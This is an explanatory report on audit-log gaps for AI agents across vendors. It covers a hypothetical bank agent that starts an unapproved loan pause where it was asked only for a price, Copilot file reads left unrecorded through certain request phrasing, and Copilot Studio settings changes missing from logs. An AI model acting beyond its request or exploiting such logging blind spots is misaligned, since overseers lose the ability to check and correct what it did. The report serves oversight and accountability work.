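# Audit logs for AI agents that run across several vendors' platforms: what is missing, why providers withhold it, and what that means for oversight

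## Which company records what when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can plan, use tools and act on other systems with little human help. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and change records in business software. An audit log is a record of who did what, to which resource and when, kept so that others can check it later. One log usually covers the whole act when a clerk changes a loan in a bank's own system, but if an agent makes the change, the record is likely to be split among several companies, each of which decides what to record and when to delete it. The deploying firm, meaning the organisation that put the agent to work, still has to answer for the result.

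Suppose a bank uses an agent to service loans. A borrower writes to ask what a three-month pause in payments would cost. The agent reads the message, looks up the loan and, instead of sending a price, starts the pause and adds the unpaid interest to the balance. The borrower finds out from a later statement and complains on day 75. The bank's rules require a staff member to approve every pause, so the bank needs to know what the agent read, why it treated a question as a request, whether anyone approved the change, and what changed in the account.

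### The loop and the companies that run it

An agent works in turns, roughly as described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026). The software around the model gives it a list of tools. The model returns a structured request to use one, and the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which may then make another request. Some loops take a handful of calls and others take thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). The bank's agent needed four calls: fetch the message, fetch the loan, fetch the bank's policy on pauses, and change the repayment schedule.

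The model only produces text that requests a change. Other software, often another company's, makes the change, so the evidence is split between companies. The bank built its agent on an agent platform, a product for building and running agents. At every turn, the platform calls a model provider, the company that runs the language model. A cloud host rents out the computers that run the bank's software. A tool server turns the model's requests into operations that other programs accept. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The change takes effect in the business application, which here is the loan system.

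The bank runs the tool server itself and buys the rest from four vendors. The model provider deletes its records after 30 days, the agent platform after 60, the cloud host after 90 and the maker of the loan system after 180. These retention periods are invented, but each matches one that a real vendor publishes in its documentation.

### What each company can record, and what it cannot see

On each turn, the model provider receives a prompt containing the agent's instructions, the borrower's message and whatever the tools have returned so far, and it produces the reply. It cannot see the loan system, so it learns that a change succeeded only if the platform passes the result back.

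How much of this the provider keeps depends on the product and the contract. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, keeps no conversation content by default, but it requires 30 days' retention for a group of models that includes Claude Fable 5.2, according to its *API and data retention*. Both companies also sell services that run a whole agent on the provider's systems, where stored sessions remain until the customer deletes them. Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not keep the customer's inputs and outputs after processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says customers with that agreement can investigate alerts using information in their own systems, but this is possible only if they saved that information.

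Different companies can hold the data for the same model, depending on which service the customer uses. If a firm calls Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the data kept under the model's 30-day rule stays in Amazon's environment, and Anthropic refers the customer to Amazon's documentation.

The agent platform is best placed to record the order of events: which tool the agent called, what result it got, how often it retried, and whether a person clicked "approve". It can't record what the loan system did internally after accepting a call. For example, UiPath sells software for automating office work, and its *Test Cloud admin guide* describes an audit page that lists the date, product, user, model and status of each AI operation, along with its inputs and outputs. An entry is visible on screen for 60 days. The customer can export it for 90 days, or 180 on the more expensive licence,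 and UiPath archives it for two or three years. Exports cut any input or output after 32,767 characters, and a customer may make only four exports a month that include inputs and outputs. UiPath's *Automation Cloud admin guide* gives the same figures for the company's main product. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a trial interface that returns every turn, model call and action of an agent session in a standard format. Each request can cover only one session, which must have begun in the previous 72 hours.

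A cloud host can record which login used which of its services, but it knows little about what the work was for. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives every customer a searchable record of the past 90 days. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* explains that this record covers only management events, such as creating a user account or deleting a virtual machine. Reading a stored file or changing an item in a database is a data event, which AWS does not log by default and may charge extra to log. Customers must also switch on logging for prompts and replies that pass through Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* warns that even then the logging captures calls made through one of the service's addresses but misses calls made through others. Google Cloud always logs configuration changes, but its *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists model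 calls, new events in an agent's session and code that the agent runs in a sandbox among the operations that are logged only if the customer has enabled "Data Access" logs.

A tool server can record the exact request and answer, but it has no access to the conversation behind them unless the agent includes it. When an outside company runs the server, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the agent sends, as OpenAI and Anthropic tell their customers. The deploying firm may not have a list of these companies. When Elastic, a maker of search and security software, began logging its developers' coding agents, it found more than 300 distinct MCP servers in use, and 86% of them had only one or two users.

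The business application holds the most dependable evidence of the outcome, because the change happened there. It can record the old value, the new value, the time and the login, but it usually doesn't detect that an agent was involved. Microsoft keeps audit records for its office software for 180 days by default, for a year for certain services if the user has a top-tier licence, and for up to ten years with an add-on. The period depends on the licence of the user whose activity produced the record, so the account an agent works under can determine how long its records are kept.

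That leaves the deploying firm, which can record whatever passes through its own machines if it sets up logging beforehand. Elastic gave hundreds of developers an agent and then noticed that it had no record of what the agent did. Its ordinary security software didn't help, because an agent runs under the developer's own account and its commands look like the developer's. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the remedy, a 280-line script that the agent software triggers at each tool call. The script logged 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in two months, but it works only at the points where the agent's vendor allows an outside program to monitor the agent.

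### Actions, decisions and telemetry

Elastic keeps an action log, which records what the agent did, down to the command and the file path. The log deliberately omits prompts and model replies, which made it easier for the company to assure developers that nobody was reading their conversations. A decision log would record what led to the action, which Elastic's log leaves out: the instructions, the retrieved information, the model's reasoning text and any human approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record both actions and decisions, including plans that the agent considered and rejected.

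Incident responders can do a lot with a record of actions alone. But only a decision log can help resolve the borrower's complaint, because everyone agrees that the schedule changed and the dispute is over whether the change had a basis.

The other distinction is between an audit log and telemetry, the data a system emits about its own operation. Engineers collect telemetry to find faults and measure speed, so losing one entry in a hundred hardly matters. That loss matters a good deal in an audit, as does whether anyone could have altered the entries afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades protection against alteration in four steps: none; a log that only accepts additions; entries linked by cryptographic hashes, so that altering one breaks the links after it; and digitally signed entries, which an outsider can verify without trusting the system that produced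 them. Only two of the approaches surveyed in the paper offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

Agent telemetry has a further weakness: it comes from the agent under review and records only what that agent attempted, as the security company Kovrr explains in *Closing the Gap* (2026). The bank's agent platform might log "schedule updated" even though the loan system rejected the update. To learn whether the attempt succeeded, someone has to compare the entry with an independent source, such as the loan system's own log. Kovrr sells software that makes this comparison, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

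### Day 75

By the time the borrower complains, the bank can draw on the records below. It never switched on logging for its own tool server.

| Holder | What the record contains | Kept for | State on day 75 | Question it answers | Can the bank still answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and replies | 30 days | Gone for 45 days | Why did the agent treat a question as a request? | No |
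| Agent platform | Order of steps, tool calls, approvals | 60 days | Gone for 15 days | Which agent run was it, what did it read, and did anyone approve? | No |
| Tool server | Nothing | – | Never existed | What exactly did the agent ask the loan system to do? | No |
| Cloud host | Machines started, permissions changed | 90 days | 15 days left | Which of the bank's programs were running? | Yes |
| Loan system | Old and new schedule, time, login | 180 days | 105 days left | What changed, when, and under which login? | Yes |
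| The bank | The borrower's message | Bank's own policy | In the mailbox | What did the borrower ask for? | Yes |

A complaints officer can compare the borrower's request for a price with the pause shown in the loan system, and reverse the pause. But the bank can't find out what caused the mistake. An instruction may have been badly worded, the policy document may have been misleading, or a member of staff may have approved the pause without reading the message. Each cause needs a different fix, and until the bank knows which it was, the agent may do the same to the next borrower who asks for a price.

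The bank also can't tell whether it broke its own rule about approvals. Nian and colleagues define this situation formally. Checking a policy π requires a certain set of fields. If even one of those fields is missing from every step of the surviving record L that could have contained it, then π(L) is undecidable, a third value alongside "comply" and "violate". Here the missing field is the approval, which only the platform had, so the answer would stay undecidable no matter how many more entries the loan system supplied.

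Two vendors' records can corroborate each other only while both exist, so the bank can compare all the records of a task only until the shortest retention period ends, in this case after 30 days. From day 31 to day 60 it has three vendors' records, from day 61 to day 90 it has two, and after that it has only the loan system's. Even if the loan system's maker doubled its retention period to 360 days, the bank could still compare all the records for only 30. The mismatch can arise even where a law sets a minimum for one party. Kovrr gives the example of a firm that keeps its AI logs for the six months that the EU's AI Act requires, alongside a cloud log kept for 90 days.

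Most of the vendors above allow some form of export, but the bank would have had to start copying the records by day 30, and the complaint did not arrive until day 75. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. That would not have helped the bank, because the period had already ended when the complaint arrived. The paper also suggests storing logs for longer from the outset wherever incidents are more likely or more serious, which would have worked for the bank.

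Real products can keep more or less data than the invented ones. On day 75, a UiPath customer would no longer see the entry on screen but could still export it, unless someone had turned off prompt saving. Under zero data retention, the model provider's row would have been empty from the first day. Anthropic might keep the session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if an automated safety system had flagged the session.

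The borrower is worse off than the bank. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a firm may promise a way to complain even though the person complaining has no identifier for the action. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found monitoring traces clearly described in 37 of them, and a way for affected people to contest an action in only one. The sample consists of unusually detailed documents and doesn't show controls that companies keep private, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if many such controls existed.

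### One login, several suspects

The loan system's log survives and lists "loan-ops" as the actor that changed the schedule at 10:42. This is a service account, a login that software uses, and five programs at the bank share it: the loan-servicing agent, an agent that deals with arrears, an agent that corrects data-entry errors, and two scripts that run at night.

The bank can rule out the scripts, which were not running at 10:42, but it cannot rule out any of the three agents. The cloud host's log shows that machines for all three had started that morning, and all three have permission to change a repayment schedule. In general, the candidates are the programs that had the login, were active at the time and could perform the operation, and more than one may remain. Additional entries under the same login do not help, because every candidate would have produced the same entry. The agent platform's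 log would have identified the agent, but only until day 60. Kovrr, discussing shared credentials of this kind, calls the set of possible actors "the honest output", and an investigator who reports only one name from such a record is guessing.

When an agent works under a person's login, the log can name that person instead of the agent. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* describes how this can happen when an agent uses a token issued to a user, so that the user appears to have done the work. (Auth0 sells login software, including a product for this problem.) On UiPath's audit page, the "User" field reads N/A for calls between services. For one class of AI activity, it contains the name of the person who created the connection, who may have had nothing to do with the run.

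Preventing this problem takes comparatively little work. AWS's log of model calls automatically includes the caller's role and session name, and the caller can add its own tags. A firm can therefore tell its agents apart later if it gives each one a separate role before they run, but it cannot assign those roles retroactively.

It is hard to say how common the problem is. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited by Surapani and colleagues, 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The other 72% would include a firm that can trace its agents in nine systems out of ten. The figure therefore doesn't show that accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments, as Surapani and colleagues infer on the condition that the survey is representative.

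### Four kinds of gap

The bank's difficulties have different causes, and fixing one does not fix another, although in each case the complaints desk can only say "we don't have that".

A record is *missing* if nobody ever made it. This is true of records from the bank's tool server, and of the data events and model calls that AWS and Google don't log until a customer asks. Neither a court order nor a cooperative vendor can produce a missing record, so the only remedy is to set up logging before the agent acts.

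A record is *incomplete* if it exists but lacks information needed to answer the question. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log showing that an agent called a database but omitting the query and the data returned. An auditor can count the call but can't reconstruct it. UiPath's truncation at 32,767 characters can also leave the record of a long prompt incomplete. Expired records are incomplete too, since what the bank has on day 75 is only part of the record that existed on day 1.

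A record is *out of reach* if it exists but the deploying firm cannot get it. After UiPath's export period ends, the archive still holds the entry, but UiPath's table lists export only for the earlier storage tier. Contracts can also put records out of reach. If the bank's agent platform buys model access on its own account, the bank has no agreement with the model provider and no standing to ask it for records. Nian and colleagues' tests do not capture this kind of gap, because the tests start with a record the auditor already has. It is also the only one of the four kinds that a vendor could close after the event by deciding to release the record.

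Finally, a record is *unjoined* if the firm can get it but cannot match it to the others. Matching requires a trace identifier, a code that passes from system to system with the task, or failing that some other field that both records share. Kovrr ran the same task on five coding agents and found that some, such as Claude Code, emitted a company email address, while GitHub's command-line agent emitted a scrambled pseudonym and Google's emitted an operating-system username. The pseudonym and username identify a person only if somebody has built a table linking them to people. Where agents hand tasks to other agents, the matching can fail at every handover. This problem affects both MCP and A2A (the Agent2Agent protocol, which agents from different makers use to pass tasks to each other). The Singapore Consensus assigns the job of keeping records coherent across organisations to whoever operates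 the orchestration layer, the software that directs the agents. At the bank, the operator could be the platform vendor, which runs the software, or the bank, which configured it, and each has some reason to think the other is responsible.

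## Microsoft Copilot: audit records that left out files and settings changes

The bank in the example could have found its gaps beforehand by checking its vendors' retention periods and which logs it had switched on. Two outside tests of Microsoft's Copilot products found gaps that those checks would have missed. Logging was on and Microsoft's documentation listed the information as recorded, but it was missing from the logs.

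The tests covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside the company's office software that finds and reads a customer's files to answer questions, and Copilot Studio, an agent platform. Both send records to the same audit log, which administrators search through a compliance portal called Purview.

### A summary with no file name in the record

When Copilot summarises a file, it should leave a "CopilotInteraction" record in the log. According to Microsoft's documentation, the record identifies the user, the time and the application, and a field called AccessedResources lists all the files, emails and other items that Copilot used for its answer. Microsoft stores the text of the prompt and the reply outside the record, so when someone asks a question in the general chat window, AccessedResources is the field that connects the person to the file.

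On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was testing a feature that Pistachio was building on this log when Korman noticed that it was unreliable. Korman writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without the log reflecting it. Users could also cause this on purpose by phrasing a request in a certain way, and it worked on any file they could ask about. Copilot opens only files that the signed-in user may open, so the flaw gave nobody access to new material, but it let users read those files without leaving a record, which matters most when the suspect is an employee.

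Accounts differ on what was left in the log. Korman writes that "the audit log is empty". heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* refers to file access without any entry at all. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* gives the most exact description, saying that there was an audit event but it did not capture the file's name. Microsoft's logs had omitted Copilot's sources before. *MC720180*, a 2024 Microsoft notice to administrators, says that the AccessedResources field had been empty in records of Copilot's use in meetings, even though Copilot had been answering from the meeting transcript.

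So the record was most likely incomplete, not missing. An investigator would have found the employee by searching for everyone who used Copilot on a given day, but not by searching for everyone who read a particular file, which is probably the first search to run after a leak.

Korman reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center. Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros then ran a single test, using the kind of request that had caused the problem, and found the file details in the audit record.

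It is hard to say how many records the flaw affected. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had described it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, so it had probably existed for at least a year. Korman concludes that any organisation with Copilot licences probably has a faulty log. Korman bases this on having come across the problem by accident, not on a count, and could not provide a screenshot because Copilot had cut the chat history short. There is stronger evidence that the flaw could be triggered deliberately, since Microsoft accepted the report and rated the flaw "important".

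### Settings changes in Copilot Studio

The other test began in a similar way, when researchers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, were studying how attackers could use Copilot Studio for phishing. They noticed that some changes to an agent's settings left no record. Microsoft publishes a list of the changes it logs and says that logging is on by default for all customers, who cannot turn it off. The researchers decided to compare the list with the log.

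They created a new agent and made several changes that should each have produced an event on the list. After 30 minutes the log contained two kinds of event, one for the agent's creation and one for a general call to the service. They waited 24 hours, to allow for slow delivery, and searched again in Purview. Nothing more had arrived. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports four missing event types and what became of them:

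| Change to the agent | September 2025 | October 2025, after the repair | Retests from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must log in to use it | Not logged | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
| Whether it sends its activity, including conversations, to a separate monitoring service | Not logged | Logged | Logged occasionally or not at all |
| Which colleagues can use it | Not logged | Logged | No gap reported |
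| Publication of a new version | Not logged | Logged | No gap reported |

The two changes that were still logged unreliably are the more serious ones. If neither was logged, a person with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and stopped the recording of its conversations without the security team having a record of either change. Anonymous conversations don't produce a CopilotInteraction record either. Datadog doesn't report that anyone did this, but says the log would not have shown it.

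Microsoft reproduced the original problem within two weeks of Datadog's report, rated it "important" and repaired the logging by 5 October. Datadog had also reported a fifth event. Microsoft replied in November that the logging for this event was working as intended, and changed the documentation to match.

The later exchange is harder to interpret. On 13 November Datadog told Microsoft that two of the repaired events had stopped appearing. In December Microsoft said it was developing another logging fix, which would be ready by 15 January. On 16 January Datadog found that one of the two events now appeared some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the behaviour, and Datadog published eight days later.

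Neither company appears to have resolved this since. Datadog Security Labs' March post described the two events as still inconsistent, and Microsoft's list still includes both.

One possible explanation is that Microsoft logged Datadog's change under the wrong label, one that investigators wouldn't think to search for. In an independent test from February 2026, a user of Microsoft's community forum changed an agent's authentication settings in a test account and found that Microsoft had logged the change under the label for updating the agent's icon (sachinajjaplar, 2026, *Copilot Studio Auditing*). Datadog's post doesn't discuss mislabeling. The test is only one user's report, but it makes it less likely that the problem was confined to Datadog's account.

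The researchers who found the two problems work for companies that benefit when customers worry about their logs. Pistachio was developing a product that reads them, and Datadog's post directs readers to detection rules that it sells. This matters less for the original findings, because Microsoft confirmed and fixed both problems, than for the inconsistency Datadog reported afterwards, which Microsoft has not confirmed. However, Microsoft said in December that another fix was coming, which would be hard to explain if there had been nothing to fix.

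### Why the log itself cannot reveal the gap

An empty AccessedResources field is normal when someone asks Copilot a general question that requires no file. While the flaw existed, the field could also be empty after Copilot had read a confidential contract. Likewise, a month with no record of an authentication change could mean that nobody changed the setting or that the log missed a change. Customers have only the log, so they cannot tell which happened.

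How much a missing record proves depends on how often the log catches the event. Let *p* be the investigator's estimate, before looking, that an employee read the file, and let *c* be the share of such readings that the log records. If the log never invents entries, then the probability that the employee read the file even though no record names it is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

Suppose *p* is 10%. If the log catches everything, an empty search result lowers the probability to zero. If it catches half, the probability falls only to about 5%. For an employee who knew the phrasing that Korman found, *c* was close to zero, so an empty result would barely have changed the investigator's estimate. Customers who trust the documentation will assume that *c* is 100%, and they can't learn otherwise from the log.

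Hash links between entries don't help with this, because they protect only entries that the system wrote in the first place.

A customer can find the gap only with evidence from outside the log. Sometimes the system's current state is enough. If an agent is open to anonymous users today but the last logged setting required a login, a change is missing from the log. This check fails if somebody has since changed the setting back, and it can't detect an unlogged file read, because reading a file doesn't change it.

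Microsoft 365 also keeps a copy of Copilot exchanges in the user's mailbox for compliance searches, as Office 365 for IT Pros describes. A firm that suspected a particular employee might have been able to work out from the replies which files Copilot had summarised, but this would have been slow and possible only if the firm still had the copies.

Microsoft offers a newer source of agent records, Agent 365, which feeds its security product Defender. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) notes that customers may need an add-on or a more expensive licence to use it. According to Microsoft's documentation, Agent 365's telemetry from Copilot Studio covers only authenticated sessions, so it would miss the anonymous conversations that Datadog was worried about. It also leaves out agents that serve several customer organisations and agents with names longer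 than 42 characters. Because these gaps are documented, customers can plan around them.

### What a test with known actions can establish

With Datadog's method, a missing record can't be mistaken for a lack of activity, because the tester already knows what happened. If the tester changed the setting at noon and the log has no record of it a day later, the log is incomplete.

The tester still has to rule out ordinary explanations for a missing record. Auditing may be off, since Microsoft doesn't enable it by default on its small-business licences (Bertram, 2026, *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer*). The record may be late, so Bertram and Datadog both allow a day. The change may not have taken effect, or the record may be there under another label, as in the forum user's test. Searching by user and time is therefore safer than searching by the name of the expected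 event. Once the tester has ruled out these explanations, one missing record proves that the log is incomplete.

A successful test proves much less. If misses occur at random, 20 successes in 20 tests rule out only a miss rate above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, and few firms will change an agent's login settings that many times to find out.

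In Korman's case, the missing records depended on how the user phrased the request, so a tester who used ordinary requests might have found nothing missing even though anyone who knew about the flaw could exploit it. In Datadog's case, they depended on the date. The same procedure succeeded for all four events in October and failed for two of them in November, presumably because something in the service had changed. Microsoft can alter a cloud product at any time without the customer installing anything, so a result from October is weak evidence about November and even weaker evidence about the previous July.

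The same limits apply to Microsoft's statement in March. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault, which shows that the logging worked under the conditions they tried, but Datadog's account may have differed in some way that matters. To settle the question, the two companies would have to examine the same change in the same account, and Microsoft would have to check whether its servers produced the event and where it went, which only Microsoft can do.

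Datadog's test also had limited coverage, because it concerned a category with nine of the 21 events that Microsoft now lists for changes to agents and their parts. A deploying firm could check the whole list every month by making the changes one at a time on a harmless test agent. A reply to the forum post recommends something similar, along with trusting the observed records over the documentation when writing alerts. This seems right for a firm that relies on these logs, but each customer would then repeat a check that Microsoft could do once for everyone.

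### Telling customers that past records are incomplete

While the fix was under way, Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman pointed out that this was not Microsoft's policy. *Toward greater transparency* (2024) had committed Microsoft to issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. Microsoft then gave a different reason: it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman accepts that this is consistent with the policy.

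On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Pistachio's account gives no separate reason for that decision. Korman made the flaw public a few days later. Microsoft also rated the Copilot Studio gap "important", and Datadog's post mentions neither a CVE nor a notice to customers.

Unlike most vulnerabilities, a fault in an audit log can leave customers with work to do after an automatic fix, because the fix affects only new records. A firm that cleared a departing employee in June 2025 because no record showed that person opening the client list has a reason to look again, and so does a firm that told a court or a regulator who had read a file. Neither will do so unless somebody tells them about the fault. Under the CVE programme's rules, which Microsoft quotes in its 2024 post, a company should publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if it requires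 action or risk assessment by others. Korman argues that the Copilot flaw required a risk assessment by customers, which is hard to dispute because only the customer knows which past decisions relied on the log.

Notifying customers would have had drawbacks. An early notice would have taught people how to hide their tracks before the fix was ready, while a later one would have told thousands of organisations that an unknown share of their records might lack a file name, which many of them could have done little about. But the danger of an early notice ended with the fix, and Bargury's talk had been public for a year by then. Microsoft had also already dealt with the burden on customers in 2024, when it added a filter for those who didn't want to see CVEs that required no action.

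Microsoft has notified customers of a gap in past logs before. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* reports that a bug in the company's internal monitoring software began disrupting the upload of log data on 2 September 2024. Customers lost some of their security records from a period of more than two weeks. Customers had nothing to install that time either. The year before, Microsoft had widened free access to its logs after criticism over the 2023 email breach. Microsoft said it had contacted every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not heard from Microsoft, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

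Microsoft may have handled the two cases differently because the customers affected by the 2024 fault were easier to identify. That fault had a start time and a list of affected services. The Copilot flaw depended on what individual users had typed, and Microsoft may not have been able to tell which empty fields were wrong. That would be a good reason to send a general notice instead of individual ones, but it doesn't justify sending no notice.

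Customers would also have had limited time to act on a notice, because Microsoft keeps audit records for 180 days by default. The last records from before the August fix expired in mid-February 2026. Customers who learn of the flaw now can no longer find out which of their records had an empty field, unless they paid for longer retention or exported their logs.

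## Claude Cowork: an agent released without audit logs, then partly covered

Claude Cowork had a larger logging gap than Microsoft's Copilot, but Anthropic disclosed it in a help article, while Microsoft's customers could not have learned from their own logs that Copilot's records were incomplete. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, started as a program on the user's computer, where it can read and change files and use connected services. It launched on 12 January 2026 as a research preview for individual subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. By March, firms on the Team and Enterprise plans also had it, with a warning that its activity did not appear in the audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports.

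Claude's audit log lists events such as sign-ins, file uploads and new conversations, but not the titles or text of chats. Only Enterprise customers get it, and they can export the past 180 days, according to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*. The Compliance API lets a firm's own software fetch those events and the text of conversations, so that lawyers can search the text or a security system can scan it. A data export is a bulk copy of the organisation's data.

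### A warning that was hard to follow

Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (archived 27 March 2026) tells firms that need audit trails for compliance, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads". But Anthropic had switched Cowork on by default, so an owner who never read the article would have had it running without an audit log. Owners could switch it off only for the whole organisation, so a bank that wanted it for marketing staff but not loan officers would have had to ask Anthropic for an exception.

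On 9 April, Anthropic made Cowork generally available and gave enterprise customers controls for separate groups of staff. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* named finance and legal among the departments already using the agent, though mostly for the work around their main tasks. The Compliance API still did not cover Cowork. On 21 May, Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026) announced 28 products built on that API and listed chats, uploaded files and projects as the content they could read. A firm that connected one of these products would have seen its employees' chats through the API, but not their Cowork sessions.

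### How storing the history on laptops produced the gap

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude chats on its own servers, and a firm can export them. Cowork kept its conversation history on the user's computer, outside Anthropic's retention rules, and administrators could not manage or export it centrally. A firm could get the history only by collecting the computer. If the firm suspected an employee, the evidence was on the machine the employee used every day.

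Records on a laptop are also easy to lose. Anthropic tells developers that Claude Code, its coding agent, stores local transcripts as plain text for 30 days by default. A user can therefore edit or delete them. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* called the lack of audit coverage "the most critical concern", because the university would have had no central view of which files the agent opened or what it did.

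Anthropic's existing exports contained nothing from Cowork because Cowork stored its session data locally. Anthropic could still have made a record, because the language model ran on its servers and Cowork sent them a request at each turn. When Anthropic extended the Compliance API to Cowork sessions in August, it built the record from those requests. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, this required no extra software on the user's machine and no data beyond what the app already sent.

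The data needed for an audit log had therefore been passing through Anthropic's systems since January. Anthropic still had to build a way to store it securely and return it to the right customer, which takes time, but its announcements don't explain why it released the agent before doing so.

### What firms gained in August 2026

On 7 July, Anthropic introduced a second version of Cowork that runs on Anthropic's servers, so people can use it from a browser or phone. The Compliance API began returning those cloud sessions on 3 August, and sessions on users' own machines, from both Cowork and Claude Code, on 11 August. Both additions were in beta until 26 August, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The original announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, still describes them as a beta. The *Compliance API FAQ* now uses that label only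 for newer additions, such as Claude's browser extension and its add-ins for Google's office apps.

Only Enterprise customers can retrieve the sessions. A firm on the Team plan can give Cowork to its whole staff but gets neither the audit log nor the Compliance API, so little has changed for it since March. The firm can stream telemetry to its own systems in a common format, OpenTelemetry, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* repeats the earlier warning that this does not replace an audit log.

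A session record contains the user's prompts, the model's replies, and the agent's tool calls with their results. It also identifies the user and timestamps each message. Suppose a loan officer at the bank had used Cowork to answer the borrower, and Cowork had started the payment pause. The record would show what the officer asked for, the borrower's message if Cowork had opened it with a tool, and the request Cowork sent to the loan system. Those are some of the facts the bank could not recover on day 75.

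The transcript would help less in explaining why Cowork treated a question as a request, because it leaves out the model's reasoning, the app's standing instructions to the model, and the tool descriptions. Anthropic's list of what a transcript contains also doesn't mention approvals. Those appear in the telemetry, which the bank would have had to collect separately. If the bank had both sources, it could match them using the user identifiers they share.

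Some of the content is incomplete too. The API cuts each tool input or text result after 10,000 bytes unless the customer requests a higher limit, up to about a megabyte. A scanned contract appears only as a placeholder. Because Anthropic builds the record from messages to the model, it shows only the commands Claude issued and the output it received. If Claude ran a script that changed 200 files and printed "done", the transcript would contain the script call and the word "done", but no separate record of the changes.

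Most of these omissions are visible, which is an improvement on Copilot's empty field. A marker shows where the standing instructions were, and a flag shows when the API has shortened a passage. But the labels can be ambiguous. "Not captured" can mean that Anthropic has no record of a message, or that its data policies prevent it from returning the record. An investigator who requests a session by its identifier gets the same "not found" error whether the session never existed, belongs to an organisation the investigator can't access, has expired, or took place under zero data retention.

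Anthropic can also change what older records show. On 24 September it removed file names and document titles from the Activity Feed, the Compliance API's list of events, including from events before that date. A firm with a key that allows access to content can still look up a name from the file's identifier. But an investigator who searches the feed by file name to see who uploaded a file will now find nothing. Searches of Copilot's log had a similar problem while it was faulty, though Anthropic, unlike Microsoft, announced the change.

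### Recording starts when someone switches it on

On an Enterprise account, only the Primary Owner can enable the Compliance API. Anthropic records sessions on users' machines and entries in the Activity Feed only while the API is on, and does not add earlier records afterwards. Anthropic stores chats whether or not the API is on, so a firm that enables the API late can still retrieve old chats that nobody has deleted. In a course for administrators, Anthropic advises setting up recording before giving staff access, because nobody can recover the missing records later.

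A bank that wants to know in December what an employee did with Cowork in May therefore can't get the session from the Compliance API, even if it had the API switched on in May. It would have to search the employee's computer, or its own telemetry if it collected any.

Once recording is on, Anthropic keeps transcripts from users' machines for six years by default, or for the period the firm has set for its conversations. The bank would still have the loan officer's transcript on day 75. A hospital probably wouldn't, because Anthropic stores these transcripts for at most 30 days in organisations that have switched on its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The hospital would have to copy them out every month to keep them longer.

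Cloud sessions are kept with no default time limit, but the user can delete them, and the firm then can't recover them through the API. If a user deletes the local history on a laptop, Anthropic's copy remains. Local sessions at first had no central record, but their record is now harder for an employee to erase than that of cloud sessions.

### Buying the same model through a cloud company

The Compliance API covers sessions on users' machines only when the user has signed in with the firm's Claude Enterprise account. It leaves out sessions that use Claude through another company's cloud service (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry), Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud, and Claude Code sessions in which a developer signs in with an API key, the credential that programs use to call the model. Whether a job leaves a transcript can therefore depend on how the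 developer signed in, even on the same laptop with the same software and model.

Firms may choose the cloud route because of regulation. Anthropic offers a version of its desktop app that sends all model calls to a provider the customer chooses. It says this version is for organisations whose security, regulatory or contractual requirements prevent them from using Anthropic's own services directly. The record that Anthropic built for compliance teams therefore leaves out some of the firms with the strictest duties.

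Anthropic has a good reason to exclude sessions on Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google runs, from the Compliance API. Those conversations go to the cloud company, so Anthropic has nothing to return. But the API also excludes Foundry sessions, even though Anthropic runs the models there and processes the conversations on Microsoft's behalf. The records a firm can retrieve therefore depend on which contract it signed, even when Anthropic handles the data in both cases.

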